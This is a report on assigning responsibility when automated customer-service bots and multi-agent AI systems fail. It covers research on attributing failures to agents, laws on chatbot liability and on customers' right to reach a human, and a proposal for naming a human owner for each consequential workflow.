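In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,600 records from seven systems for building teams of agents, which worked on coding, mathematics and general tasks. They read 150 records closely and identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: poor system design, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking of the result. Human annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). According to *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), an AI model that labelled the records matched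 the experts with 94% accuracy.

Identifying which agent caused a particular failure, and at which step, is much harder. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) gathered 184 failures from 127 teams of agents. Software generated 126 of the teams, and people designed the other, Magentic-One, by hand. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the failures, almost half an hour per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before discussing them.

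The experts looked for the "decisive error", the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have turned failure into success. Zhang and colleagues then asked AI models to find it by reading the whole log at once, reading one step at a time, or repeatedly choosing which half of the log contained the mistake. The best method for identifying the agent at fault was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for identifying the step was right 14.2% of the time. Random guesses would have found the right step 11.6% of the time. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, accuracy fell to nearly zero.

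Models have improved a lot since then. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on the same failures, using both the simple whole-log method and a new method that uses a map of how the agents influenced one another. None of the methods in the table had access to the correct answer to the team's task.

| Method | Right agent, generated teams | Right step, generated teams | Right agent, Magentic-One | Right step, Magentic-One |
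|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29% | 19% | 12% | 4% |
| Whole log, GPT-4o | 51% | 14% | 53% | 4% |
| One step at a time, GPT-4o | 26% | 15% | 33% | 9% |
| Whole log, Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 46% | 50% | 22% |
| Influence map, Claude Opus 5 | 71% | 55% | 64% | 29% |

Much of the gain in finding the step came from the newer model, since the simple method also improved sharply. Logs from the generated teams have at most ten steps, while those from Magentic-One can have more than a hundred. On the Magentic-One logs, even the best result in the table misses the decisive step about seven times in ten. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) introduced a method that identifies the right Magentic-One agent more often, 72% of the time, but is no better at finding the step. In October 2026, *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* reported the best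 step accuracy in its own comparison, though every method still found the agent far more often than the step.

These methods may be more useful for finding patterns than for settling individual disputes. In the Magentic-One logs, all three of the original methods correctly identified the agent that made the most decisive errors overall. A seller could perhaps use them to find which referral loses the most customers, even if it couldn't explain what happened to a particular buyer.

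The definition of a decisive error also fits a referral loop badly. In the lamp case, either the carrier or the seller could have ended the matter by making a decision. The rule picks the earliest such point, so it would place the error with the carrier only because the buyer went there first. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that many failures have several valid explanations, and that AI models look worse than they are when a test accepts only one.

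Another approach is to create failures with a known cause. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failures that researchers made by planting an error in a successful run and keeping the cases where it changed the result. This makes it much more certain who caused each failure. But because every failure in the collection has a culprit by design, it doesn't cover cases caught in a loop of reasonable rules, where there may be no culprit.

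### A record designed for disputes

Du and Chen designed Audita for groups of AI agents and robots whose owners may blame each other after an accident. The system is meant to give the owners a record they can all trust and a way to attribute the accident to more than one cause.

Each message in the record includes its sender, its content, references to the earlier messages it acts on, the sender's intended effect, and a digital signature. Audita adds delivery receipts and seals the messages in batches, so anyone who holds the seal can detect a later change or deletion.

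The operator defines the bad outcome, which for the lamp might be "no decision within 14 days". Audita then works through the record:

1. It collects the verified messages that led to the outcome, along with any required action that nobody took.
2. It discards messages whose effects never reached the outcome.
3. It calculates which of the remaining messages and omissions made a difference.
4. It reruns the events without each suspected cause, to confirm that the outcome would have been avoided or become less likely.
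5. It compares each party's conduct with the duties registered for that party beforehand.

The third step gives each cause a degree of responsibility. Let *x* be the number of messages or omissions that must change together to prevent the outcome, and *w* the number of other events that the analysis has to hold fixed. The degree is:

1/(*x* + *w*)

If two bots each cancel the same order, removing one cancellation still leaves the order cancelled. Both have to change, so *x* is 2, *w* is 0, and each bot's degree is 1/2. If either the seller or the carrier could have ended the lamp case alone, and both had a registered duty to do so, each would have a degree of 1. Unlike the shares in *The Accountability Horizon*, these degrees don't have to add up to 1.

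Du and Chen tested Audita on a group of AI agents solving school mathematics problems. The group consisted of a planner, three solvers, an agent that combined their answers and a checker. Du and Chen planted faults in three sets of 480 cases and measured how far the responsibility each method assigned was from the true values, with zero being a perfect score. Without access to the correct answers, Audita had an error of 0.159, compared with 0.589 for an AI judge that named a single culprit.

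Audita was also tested on more than 1,000 simulated incidents in a factory with several robots, based on patterns in 42 public accident records. It assigned responsibility correctly in every pattern tested. In 300 accidents that were nobody's fault, it blamed no one, while the AI judges always named somebody, even though their instructions offered "NONE" as an answer. The "true" values came from the same theory of responsibility that Audita applies, so these results show that Audita follows the theory, but not that a court or a customer would agree with it.

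Nobody can rerun the 184 failures from Zhang and colleagues. On these, a reduced version of Audita identified the right agent 40.8% of the time, while ordinary AI judges using the same model did so 41% to 51% of the time. Audita's advantage therefore depends on being able to replay events, which requires a lot from the companies involved.

#### What the companies would have to agree on

Audita assumes that everyone's software can run again exactly as before, that the parties influence each other only through the recorded channel, and that nobody steals a signing key. To use it in the lamp case, the seller, the carrier and the card issuer would have to write to one record, sign their messages and make their bots available for replay. A bot that uses a supplier's hosted model may reply differently when replayed, so its replay would provide only statistical evidence.

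Referrals are a particular problem for tracing that relies on a recorded channel, because the case leaves the record when a buyer clicks a link and types the story again. In one test, Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination between agents outside the channel. Audita missed some of the responsibility (0.157 on its scale) but didn't shift any blame to the innocent. Every handoff in the lamp case happens this way, so the record could contain four apparently unrelated chats.

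Even with a perfect record, Audita might clear all three companies. It finds a party at fault only if that party breached a registered duty and the breach contributed to the outcome. The bots in the lamp case followed their rules. If the seller had registered a duty to decide every missing-parcel claim within 14 days, the same events would count as a breach. When Du and Chen changed the duties but not the events, the finding of fault changed in 69.8% of cases. Somebody therefore has to decide each company's duties to the customer before the software can identify who breached them.

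### Whether the customer can use the record

Companies might keep excellent records that don't help the people affected. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examines what public documents reveal about AI agents that act without step-by-step supervision. It covers 63 documents detailed enough to study: 46 research papers and 17 others, including technical manuals, engineering notes and governance frameworks.

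One main coder marked whether each document showed a given safeguard clearly, partly, unclearly or not at all. The standard for a clear mark was strict: a route for challenging an action had to be able to lead to a review or remedy, so a feedback form with no documented review didn't count. Forty documents clearly showed which tools an agent could use, and 37 clearly showed some record of its actions. Only two clearly showed a way to undo or repair an action's effects. Only one, which concerned AI design in general rather than a working agent, clearly showed a way to challenge an action.

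Shi and DiFranzo found clear effects on people other than the user in 30 documents, but these rarely came with notice to those people or a way to challenge what had happened. They give no separate count for notice. The lamp buyer could be in this position if the seller's agent delegated the search to the carrier's agent. The buyer would have to accept the answer "delivered" without knowing that the second agent existed.

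These counts don't show how many companies lack such safeguards. A company may handle complaints through a procedure that isn't in its technical documents, and Shi and DiFranzo chose documents for their technical detail. They also don't report having a second coder check the marks independently, which matters because many were "partial" or "unclear".

Shi and DiFranzo suggest a short record that gives a reference number for the action, the authority behind it, the organisation responsible and a way to get it corrected. A customer doesn't need the full technical log, which could expose other people's data. For the lamp, the record could state that the seller's bot had referred the claim to the carrier under a particular rule, and give the address of someone who could review the referral. The buyer could then send the same reference to the card issuer.

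The reviewer might still refuse to pay. Du and Chen describe Audita's verdict as evidence for insurers, regulators and courts, and leave them to divide legal liability. In the ebike case, it was clear without a better trace that FedEx had lost the bike, but that didn't settle who had to pay the buyer back.

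## Who must answer in law?

A complete record of the lamp case would show what each company did, but not which of them had to put things right. That depends on the law, which can affect a referral loop in four ways:

- It can make a company answer for what its own bot says and does.
- It can give the customer a route to a person.
- It can require a company to assign someone to oversee an automated system.
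- It can decide which of several companies must act.

Most of the new laws about customer service bots give customers a way to reach a person. The rules best able to end a loop of handoffs are older, and most of them don't mention bots.

The evidence is legislation, one tribunal decision, and accounts of the newest rules by law firms and journalists. It shows what companies have to do, or may soon have to do, but not whether customers get out of loops faster as a result.

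### Companies answer for their own bots

In November 2022, after a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the bot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The bot replied that customers could apply for the reduction up to 90 days after buying a ticket, even if they had already travelled. It also linked to a page stating that the airline would not reduce a fare after the trip. Moffatt paid full price to fly from Vancouver to Toronto and back, then applied within the 90 days. Air Canada refused, although an employee later admitted that the bot had used "misleading words".

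Moffatt took the airline to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a bot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal took this to mean that the bot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It found that the bot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

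The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which is when someone carelessly makes a false statement and a person who reasonably relies on it loses money. Air Canada owed its customers reasonable care and hadn't taken enough to keep the bot accurate. It couldn't explain why a customer should have to check one part of its website against another. The tribunal ordered it to pay C$650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

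The decision doesn't bind other courts, and its reasoning wouldn't help the lamp buyer much. The seller's bot gave false information when it repeated that the carrier had delivered the parcel, but the buyer never relied on it because they knew straight away that it was wrong.

California has put a similar principle into a statute. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute doesn't create a new duty, so the person suing still needs a claim under other law. It defines AI as a system that infers from its input how to produce an output, so it probably doesn't cover a scripted phone menu.

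AB 316 still lets defendants present evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable, and whether somebody else was partly at fault. A company in a referral loop may need only the last of these, since a seller that can blame the carrier has no reason to blame its own bot.

New York City's consumer agency and two other city agencies also warned, in a policy statement on 1 October 2026, that nobody can avoid responsibility for breaking the law "because of reliance on an algorithm, AI, or other technology" (Legal 500, *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda*, 2026). Less than three weeks later, the consumer agency proposed adding this principle and much more specific duties to its rules.

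### New York City's proposal

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection announced its proposal on 20 October 2026 as a ban on customer service "doom loops". Sundaram (2026) reports in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* that the rule would cover any customer service system in which technology does all or "substantially all" of the communicating. That includes phone menus, keyword bots and AI agents. Samuel Levine, the department's head, said the rule would apply to any company doing business in the city, wherever it is based.

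Legal 500 lists three practices that the rule would prohibit as deceptive and unconscionable:

- failing to tell customers promptly that they are dealing with an automated system
- claiming to offer customer service while "repeatedly and unreasonably" sending people to menus that don't address their question, or giving them irrelevant or wrong answers
- failing to offer a one-step transfer to a person or, if no person is available, instructions for reaching one

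A button, a voice command or a menu option would be enough to transfer a customer to a person. *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot 'doom loops' in New York* (Gold, 2026) describes the transfer as a route for requests that a chatbot can't fulfil. But customers wouldn't have to justify asking for a person or go through more automated steps, according to the news site Infobae, so they wouldn't need to prove that the chatbot had failed.

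According to Infobae, when nobody is available or the queue is unreasonably long, the company could give the customer opening hours, a phone number, a live chat, an email address, a form, or a way to leave a message with a stated time for a reply, instead of transferring them. Some of these are much weaker than a transfer. Under the stricter test in *SCOPE*, giving a customer an email address doesn't count as escalation.

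A company that offered none of these routes would face a rebuttable presumption, according to a summary in the National Law Review. If the department showed that the routes were missing, it could treat the practice as deceptive and unconscionable unless the company proved otherwise. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) explains that the department can't currently challenge a practice as unconscionable until it has completed a lengthy rulemaking process.

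#### Records and penalties

Companies would have to keep machine-readable records for at least three years. According to WilmerHale, these include logs of every covered interaction, the disclosures customers received, yearly totals, and proof of the other ways the company offered to reach a person. Infobae also lists contracts and licences for the system, which should help the department identify the supplier.

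These records could make a referral loop much easier to trace. The head of the department can issue subpoenas, so its investigators could compare the seller's logs with the carrier's and see the buyer going back and forth between them. They would still need a reason to look at both companies.

The penalty would be $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for each later one. The $3,500 penalty would apply only if the violation came within two years of an earlier penalty under the same provision, according to Infobae, and companies might also have to compensate customers. The total would depend on what the city counts as one violation. A company fined once for a missing button would owe $525, but if each of 1,000 conversations counted as a first violation, it would owe $525,000.

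Customers might also be able to sue under a separate city bill, the POWER Act, which would let individuals and nonprofit organisations bring claims over deceptive, unfair and otherwise unlawful practices. The National Law Review expects that a breach of the chatbot rule could support such a claim, with statutory penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Those penalties would make it much more worthwhile to sue over a missing lamp than the price of the lamp alone would.

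#### Timetable and coverage

Sources disagree about the timetable. Sundaram and La Nación's *Mamdani quiere obligar a las empresas a ofrecer atención humana* put the public hearing on 19 November. The National Law Review reports that written comments also close that day, while Legal 500 gives 18 December for both the hearing and the comment deadline. Infobae reports a hearing on 19 November and comments until 18 December. Infobae's version is the most likely, since its hearing date matches most of the other sources and its comment deadline matches Legal 500, but only the city's own notice can confirm the dates.

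The rule isn't yet in force on any of these dates. WilmerHale still described it as a proposal on 26 November, and the POWER Act was also pending. The National Law Review said the department might act before the holiday shopping season, but that looks unlikely if comments close a week before Christmas. Companies would then get a transition period of unknown length.

It is also unclear whether the rule would apply to banks. Infobae, citing Bloomberg Law, reports that it wouldn't cover companies under federal jurisdiction, including airlines and national banks. The National Law Review says the proposal could significantly affect banks, and leaves open whether federal law overrides it. In a New York version of the lamp case, the rule might therefore cover the seller but not the card issuer.

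It is also unclear whether the proposal would apply to the carrier. The proposal defines customer service as help that a merchant gives a consumer with matters such as refunds, complaints and disputes "in relation to the sale or purchase of a good or service". The lamp buyer bought nothing from the carrier, which regards the seller as its customer. The department could argue that the dispute concerns the sale of a lamp, whoever sold it, but a carrier would have good reason to contest that.

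Steven Fulop, head of the business group Partnership for New York City, asked how anyone would decide whether a chatbot had solved a problem. He has a point, because people can disagree about whether an answer was unresponsive. An inspector can check for a transfer button in a minute, so the city may enforce that part most. But a button doesn't guarantee a decision, and Adam Levitin, a Georgetown law professor, doubts that employees bound by scripts would solve customers' problems.

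### Rights to a person elsewhere

Levine hopes other places will copy the proposal, but California has already passed a similar law. Hunton's *California’s New Chatbot Law Requires Human Customer-Service Access* explains that Assembly Bill 1609 takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to businesses that serve customers in California and have more than $500 million in annual US revenue, and it covers phone and digital channels whether or not they use AI. During business hours, these businesses must give customers a simple way to leave the automated system and ask for a person.

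The company must then make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes, or give them an appointment time within one business day. It must also try to keep any single wait to 15 minutes and the total wait to an hour. Missing these targets isn't automatically a violation. Outages and emergencies excuse delays, and the time limits don't apply to enquiries by email, web form or voicemail.

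Penalties run up to $5,000 for the first violation and $10,000 for later ones. Customers can't sue directly under AB 1609, but Hunton warns that they may be able to use a violation as the basis for a claim under California's general unfair competition law.

The hour applies to each company separately. If the lamp buyer dealt with three large companies in California, calling each one once could mean about three hours on hold, even if all three met their targets. AB 1609 also sets no deadline for deciding the case.

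Other state laws do less. Legislators in 37 states had introduced more than 120 chatbot bills by October 2026, Sundaram reports, but most of the laws that passed deal with disclosure and safety, especially for children. Maine and Utah, for example, have focused on telling people that they are talking to a bot. Disclosure would not help the buyer in the lamp case, who could know that each system was a bot and still have no one to turn to.

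From 19 June 2026, European Union rules under Directive 2023/2673 let consumers of financial services sold at a distance ask for human intervention when they deal with a company's online tools. They can ask before signing a contract, but afterwards only "in justified cases". The right is part of a duty to explain the contract, so it suits someone choosing a credit card better than someone disputing a payment. It wouldn't cover the seller or the carrier.

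Spain's customer service law, Ley 10/2025, goes further. It covers large companies in general and basic services such as energy, telecoms, transport, post and finance. Companies can't make an answering machine or similar system the only way to get help, and they must aim to answer 95% of calls within three minutes. The law took effect in December 2025 and gave companies a year to adapt.

The laws in New York, California and the EU give the customer someone to talk to. Spain's also requires an outcome, because the companies it covers must resolve a complaint within 15 working days. That deadline is the most useful part of the law for someone caught in a loop. A company can resolve a complaint by refusing it, but in the lamp case even a refusal from the seller would let the buyer take the dispute to the card issuer.

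The deadline might not end every loop. The carrier could reply on the tenth day that the complaint is a matter for the seller, and argue that this reply resolves the complaint. An authority would then have to decide whether a referral counts as a resolution.

### Assigning someone to oversee the system

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system to assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them in the work. Article 14 requires makers of these systems to design them so that these people can override an output or stop the system. Together, these duties resemble part of what a named owner does.

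Article 26 lets a company spread oversight across several people and doesn't require it to tell customers who they are. The overseer must watch how the system works, while a named owner must also correct outcomes and explain them. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but the organisation, not any one employee, must provide it.

The requirement for an overseer is also limited to high-risk uses, which include credit scoring, recruitment, pricing life and health insurance, and deciding who gets public benefits. Answering questions about parcels isn't on the list. The card issuer would need an overseer for AI that decides who gets a credit card, but probably not for a bot that handles complaints about missing goods.

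The EU has also postponed most of the high-risk duties, which were due to start in August 2026. Under a July amendment to the act, they now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts.

Even if Article 26 covered customer service, each company would assign its own overseer. The seller's and the carrier's overseers would each check that their own company's bot gave the right link, but neither would have to find out where the other's link led. The seller's overseer could do the job properly by checking only the seller's own system, and so miss the circle. An overseer who tried the whole route could discover it and change the seller's rule.

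Some laws hold individuals responsible more directly. UK financial regulation makes senior managers personally answerable for the areas they run. In January 2026, New York's consumer department sued a delivery company, Motoclick, and its chief executive over unpaid minimum wages. WilmerHale treats this as a sign that the department will pursue executives personally. But it is only a lawsuit, and it concerns pay, so it doesn't show that an executive would have to answer for a referral rule.

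### Deciding which company must act

Passengers who booked through an online travel agency used to be sent back and forth for a refund when the airline cancelled their flight. The airline told them to ask the agency, which had taken the payment, and the agency replied that it had already passed the money to the airline.

Under a rule the US Department of Transportation adopted in April 2024, the "merchant of record" must pay any refund a passenger is owed. This is the company whose name appears on the passenger's card statement for the ticket. If that company is a travel agency, it must pay even if the airline now holds the money, and the two companies can settle the debt between themselves. The normal deadline is seven business days for card payments and 20 calendar days for other methods.

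The passenger can identify the responsible company without knowing anything about the contract between the airline and the agency. The agency may still need the airline to confirm that it cancelled the flight, and the agency's deadline depends on that confirmation. But that is for the two companies to settle, and the passenger doesn't have to relay messages between them.

The rule may change. In September 2025 the department announced plans to rewrite its definition of a cancelled flight, which affects who is entitled to a refund. The merchant-of-record duty is a separate provision, but a passenger relying on it should check the current regulation. The duty covers only air travel.

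#### Rules that already cover the lamp

If the lamp buyer lives in Britain, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 keeps the lamp at the seller's risk until it comes into the buyer's physical possession, unless the buyer arranged the carrier. So if the lamp never arrived, the seller has to deal with the problem itself rather than send the buyer to the carrier. The seller can then make its own claim against the carrier.

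The card issuer may be responsible too. Under section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974, a buyer who paid by credit card can claim from the card issuer as well as the seller if the seller broke the contract and the goods cost more than £100 and up to £30,000. That includes the £140 lamp but not the £20 cushion. Section 75 doesn't cover debit card payments, and it may not cover a purchase through a marketplace, depending on how the payment was made.

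Section 75 doesn't require the buyer to get a refusal from the seller first. The card issuer's bot may be requesting one because it is following the procedure for a chargeback, in which the issuer asks the seller's bank to return a payment under the card network's rules. A bot set up to handle only chargebacks could turn away a buyer who has a legal claim against the issuer itself.

In the United States, credit card customers can dispute a charge as a billing error if the goods never arrived. They must write to the card issuer within 60 days of the statement, and the issuer must then resolve the dispute within two billing cycles and no more than 90 days. This might have helped the ebike buyer, depending on how he paid and when he complained.

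These laws make one company responsible, but that company still has to find out what happened. US credit bureaus often met their duty to investigate by repeating the lender's answer. A seller could decide the lamp claim within a day by reading the carrier's tracking entry. A rule that assigns responsibility works much better if the company must also look at evidence other than the disputed record.

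### What each rule would do for the lamp buyer

| What the rule does | What the buyer would gain | Would it end the loop? |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a company answer for its own bot | A claim if they lost money by believing a bot | No, because the buyer never believed the parcel had arrived |
| Gives the customer a route to a person | An employee at each company the rule covers | Only if one of them can approve a refund or refuse it in writing |
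| Requires a company to assign an overseer | Nothing directly | Only if the overseer finds the circle and changes the referral rule |
| Decides which company must act | One company that can't send them elsewhere | Yes, if it has to examine the evidence and decide by a deadline |

New York's ban on unhelpful answers might cover a little more than the table suggests. The buyer returned to the seller's bot and got the carrier's link again, so the department could argue that the seller repeatedly gave an unresponsive answer. But if the department counts repetition only within one company, three companies could each send the buyer away once without breaking the rule.

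The effect of a law requiring an employee between the bot and the next company depends heavily on the employee's authority. In the earlier invented example, the bot at each of three companies settled 10% of cases, 20% of customers gave up and 70% went on to the next company. If the employees added by such a law can only read out the same referral, a third of cases are eventually settled, as before.

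Now suppose the employees can settle half the cases that reach them. Each company then settles 45% of its cases and refers 35%. If *s* is again the chance that a case is ever settled:

*s* = 0.45 + 0.35*s*

*s* = 0.45/0.65 ≈ 69%

If the law instead requires one company to decide every case that reaches it and the other two to send customers straight there, 80% of the customers who start elsewhere get a decision. The other 20% give up at the first company. Customers who start at the responsible company all get a decision, assuming nobody gives up while waiting. Only that company needs employees who can decide cases.

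The British lamp buyer may already have something close to this. The card issuer normally has eight weeks to send a final response to a complaint. If it rejects the complaint or misses the deadline, the buyer can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free for consumers. The ombudsman can examine the evidence and order the issuer to pay, and the decision binds the issuer if the buyer accepts it.

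Section 75 doesn't require a credit card customer to get a refusal from the seller before claiming from the card company. This closes the accountability gap only for customers who know the rule. Customers who believe the bot's advice will go back to the seller for a refusal they don't need.

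## How can an organisation name a human owner for each consequential workflow?

Even where the law makes one company responsible for a decision, it seldom specifies which employee will make it. The company can do so by naming an owner for each consequential workflow, meaning a process whose outcome affects someone's money, health, access, legal position or safety. The owner is one person with the authority to stop the workflow, inspect it, correct its outcomes and explain them.

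The procedure has six steps:

1. List the company's workflows by outcome.
2. Decide which of them are consequential.
3. Name one person for each, and a deputy.
4. Write down that person's powers.
5. Connect every escalation to that person.
6. Replace them when they leave or change jobs.

This procedure is a proposal drawn from the failures already described, published frameworks, and a few companies' accounts of their own practice. No organisation seems to have published a trial of the whole procedure.

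### Start with what customers need decided

A company that wants to name owners will probably start from its existing list of software. The lamp seller's list might show a website bot, a phone menu, an order system and a feed of the carrier's tracking data. Each could have an owner who truthfully reports that the system is working. But refunding a buyer for a parcel that never came depends on all four systems and on the carrier, so that workflow wouldn't be on the list. In Tian Pan's account of the escalation queue, both teams likewise looked after their own software while nobody looked after the waiting customer.

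To list workflows by outcome, the company can start with the reasons people contact it and write each one as a decision somebody needs. For each decision, it should note every way the case can end, including when the customer gets a link or hears nothing. Two decisions can share a workflow if the same person could make both from the same evidence. A retailer might put lost and damaged parcels together, but a refusal to open a credit account would need its own entry.

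Naming an owner for each workflow also keeps the number of owners manageable. Microsoft expects organisations to run "thousands, maybe millions" of AI agents, and says each needs a human sponsor. But a person who sponsors 5,000 agents can't keep track of what each one tells customers. A retailer with that many agents might make only a few dozen kinds of decision for its customers.

### Which workflows are consequential?

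Whether a workflow needs an owner depends on what would happen to the customer if it gave a wrong answer or never gave one. A company that considers only wrong answers will miss referral loops, in which systems keep passing the customer to one another. Refunds need an owner, even for a £20 cushion, but the shop's opening hours don't. The company can still put less effort into small refunds.

Dayos, an automation company in Singapore, describes one way to grade the effort in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). Dayos scored each type of internal IT request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review every step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, go to an AI agent alone, and a reviewer audits a sample of its actions every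 two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer must approve it. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

The scores would need some adjustment for customers. Dayos treats access requests as low-risk because they are reversible, but the people making them are colleagues, who can complain in person. A customer locked out of an account may have no way to ask for access back. A reversible decision can also become irreversible with time. In Schiff's case, FedEx could have redirected the refrigerated medicine on Saturday morning, but by Monday it would have been too late. The scores are therefore better for setting how fast a person must decide than for choosing which consequential workflows can go without an owner.

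### One person and a deputy

The owner has to be senior enough to spend money and change a referral rule, but junior enough to read individual cases. At a medium-sized retailer, that is more likely to be the head of customer care than the chief executive. Staff can decide cases under the owner's authority, but the owner answers for their decisions and for any case that nobody decides.

A committee is a poor owner for a workflow. It can approve a rule, but nobody has the authority to make an exception between meetings, and each member can blame the others afterwards. A shared inbox is also a poor owner, because a message can sit in it for a month without any employee having failed to do their job. The committee can still give advice and the inbox can still collect cases, as long as one person has to answer for the result.

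The deputy needs the same powers as the owner. The company should also record which of the two is on duty at any hour, or each may assume the other is dealing with a case.

The owner's job differs from two others that companies may confuse with it:

| Job | Answers for | In the lamp case |
|---|---|---|
| Named owner | Whether customers get a proper decision | Why nobody decided about the £140 |
| Technical owner | Whether the software works as configured | Whether the bot reads the order correctly, and how quickly the carrier's link can be taken out |
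| Reviewer | Whether the controls on both work | Whether sampled cases reached a person who could decide |

A technical owner who sees a bot reply within two seconds and never crash has little reason to suspect a problem. The reviewer shouldn't report to the named owner or the technical owner, since few people audit their own manager well. In a small firm, one person may have to be both owners, but someone else, perhaps from outside, should be the reviewer.

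PwC Singapore divides the work in a similar way for an internal tool that drafts reports, according to its case study in the IMDA framework. A "use case owner" remains accountable for responsible use of the tool, while one team builds and monitors it and another advises on risk.

The word "owner" can mislead. In Entra Agent ID, Microsoft's system for managing AI agents' identities, an agent's owner is the technical administrator who looks after its settings and credentials. Microsoft calls the business person who answers for the agent's purpose its sponsor. A company that copied the "owner" field into its register of named owners would list the technical administrators instead of the sponsors.

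### Powers in writing

IBM (2026) surveyed 2,000 senior technology executives and found that two-thirds of the chief information and technology officers were being held accountable for AI systems they didn't fully control. IBM sells tools for controlling AI, so it has a commercial interest in this finding. A named owner without powers would be in the same position and would make a convenient scapegoat, so the organisation should write down what the owner has the power to do.

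To stop the workflow, the owner needs a control that removes one referral rule and sends those cases to staff, since switching off the whole bot might leave customers without help. Staff must also still know how to handle those cases. IMDA warns that employees may forget how to run a process by hand once agents take it over.

An owner may hesitate to stop something they can't restart. Microsoft lets a sponsor disable an agent, but its documentation has been inconsistent about whether the sponsor can turn it back on. According to Entra Diff's *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), which tracks changes to that documentation, a September revision settled that sponsors can't, so if they disable the wrong agent, a technical owner or an administrator has to restore it.

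To inspect a case, the owner needs the chats, the order record and whatever the supplier's software logged. The contract with the supplier has to allow this access. IMDA suggests checking whether a supplier can provide logs of what its agents did and, if it can't, giving the agents a narrower job or choosing another product.

Correcting an outcome can involve more than the customer's own case. In the Assurant dispute, the false loss report kept causing trouble after the company apologised for it. The owner should be able to have an error removed from every system that received it, and to change the rule that caused it. Explaining an outcome means giving the customer written reasons and a way to appeal. If the company's lawyers want to check the wording, they can approve standard letters in advance so that their review doesn't delay each refusal by a week.

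The owner also needs money to spend, with a limit for each case and for each month. The IMDA framework also describes a possible model, a system used by Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly payroll run, the company's human resources director gives the payroll agent an authorisation that caps the total transfer, and the system blocks anything above the cap. The owner of a refund workflow could set a monthly cap for the refund bot in the same way, and the record would then show who had authorised the bot's payments.

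Someone must also be able to overrule automated agents when they conflict. IMDA gives the example of a support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while a second agent, meant to protect revenue, blocks refunds above a certain amount. Both would be following their instructions, but the customer would be promised a refund and then denied it.

### Escalations and departures

Every route by which a customer can ask for a decision should lead to the owner or the owner's staff, including chat requests to speak to a person, complaint letters, messages from other companies and enquiries from an ombudsman. An alert should go to a particular person, with a deadline for acknowledging it. If nobody acknowledges it by then, it should go to the deputy and then to the owner's manager. The human-touch rate would show whether people act on what they receive.

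Somebody also has to retest the path whenever the company adds software to it. IMDA recommends that companies define which changes trigger a review, such as a new model or a modified tool. In Pan's account, adding the triage agent should have triggered a review, since it took over a queue that another team's agent relied on.

The company should choose what each workflow does by default when nobody responds. IMDA suggests that a system deny an action by default if the human supervisor is unreachable, which is sensible when an agent tries to delete a database. In a refund dispute, denying or waiting hurts the buyer, who may not even receive the refusal they need, so for cheap goods the better default may be to pay.

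According to Microsoft's guide for administrators, its software automatically passes a departing sponsor's role to the sponsor's manager. This keeps the role filled, but the manager may not know what they are now responsible for. A company could treat the manager as a temporary owner for two weeks, until a successor accepts the job in writing and reviews the open cases with whoever has been handling them. People also change jobs within a company, so the personnel department has to check the register for transfers as well as departures.

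### Across the boundary between companies

The seller's named owner can't give orders to the carrier, but the two companies can name a counterpart in their contract, a person at the carrier who answers for its part in a dispute. The contract can also name a deputy and set a time to reply. IMDA advises companies to spell out each party's obligations in contracts, especially on security, performance and data protection, and a counterpart for disputes would fit alongside those terms. Without one, a company can end up like the mortgage company in the CFPB complaint, which had no better way to reach the company that held the credit report than its customer did.

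Restrictions on AI agents can make a counterpart more necessary. According to its case study in the IMDA framework, the drug company MSD keeps agents built into other companies' software within that software by default, because nobody may have exhaustively tested what they do across platforms. This is prudent, but a person then has to move any case that spans platforms from one to the next.

The case also needs a number that travels with it, and a rule about who holds it. Under the sender-keeps-the-case rule, a company that wants to pass on a case keeps it until the other company accepts it:

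1. The sender offers the case, with its file and the decision it is asking for.
2. The receiver accepts, declines with a reason, or lets the time for an answer run out.
3. If the receiver accepts, it holds the case and tells the customer who will decide and by when.
4. Otherwise the sender still holds the case and has to decide it.

Email has worked in much this way for decades. Under the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol, the standard that mail servers use, the sending server keeps responsibility for a message until the receiving server confirms that it has accepted the message. Without that confirmation, the sending server tries again, and eventually reports the failure to whoever wrote the message.

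With this rule, exactly one company holds the case at any moment, and a buyer can always find out which. But the rule doesn't force that company to decide, and two companies could keep accepting the case from each other. So the deadline should keep running when a case moves, and a company that receives a case it has already held should have to decide it. Asking another company for evidence doesn't move the case.

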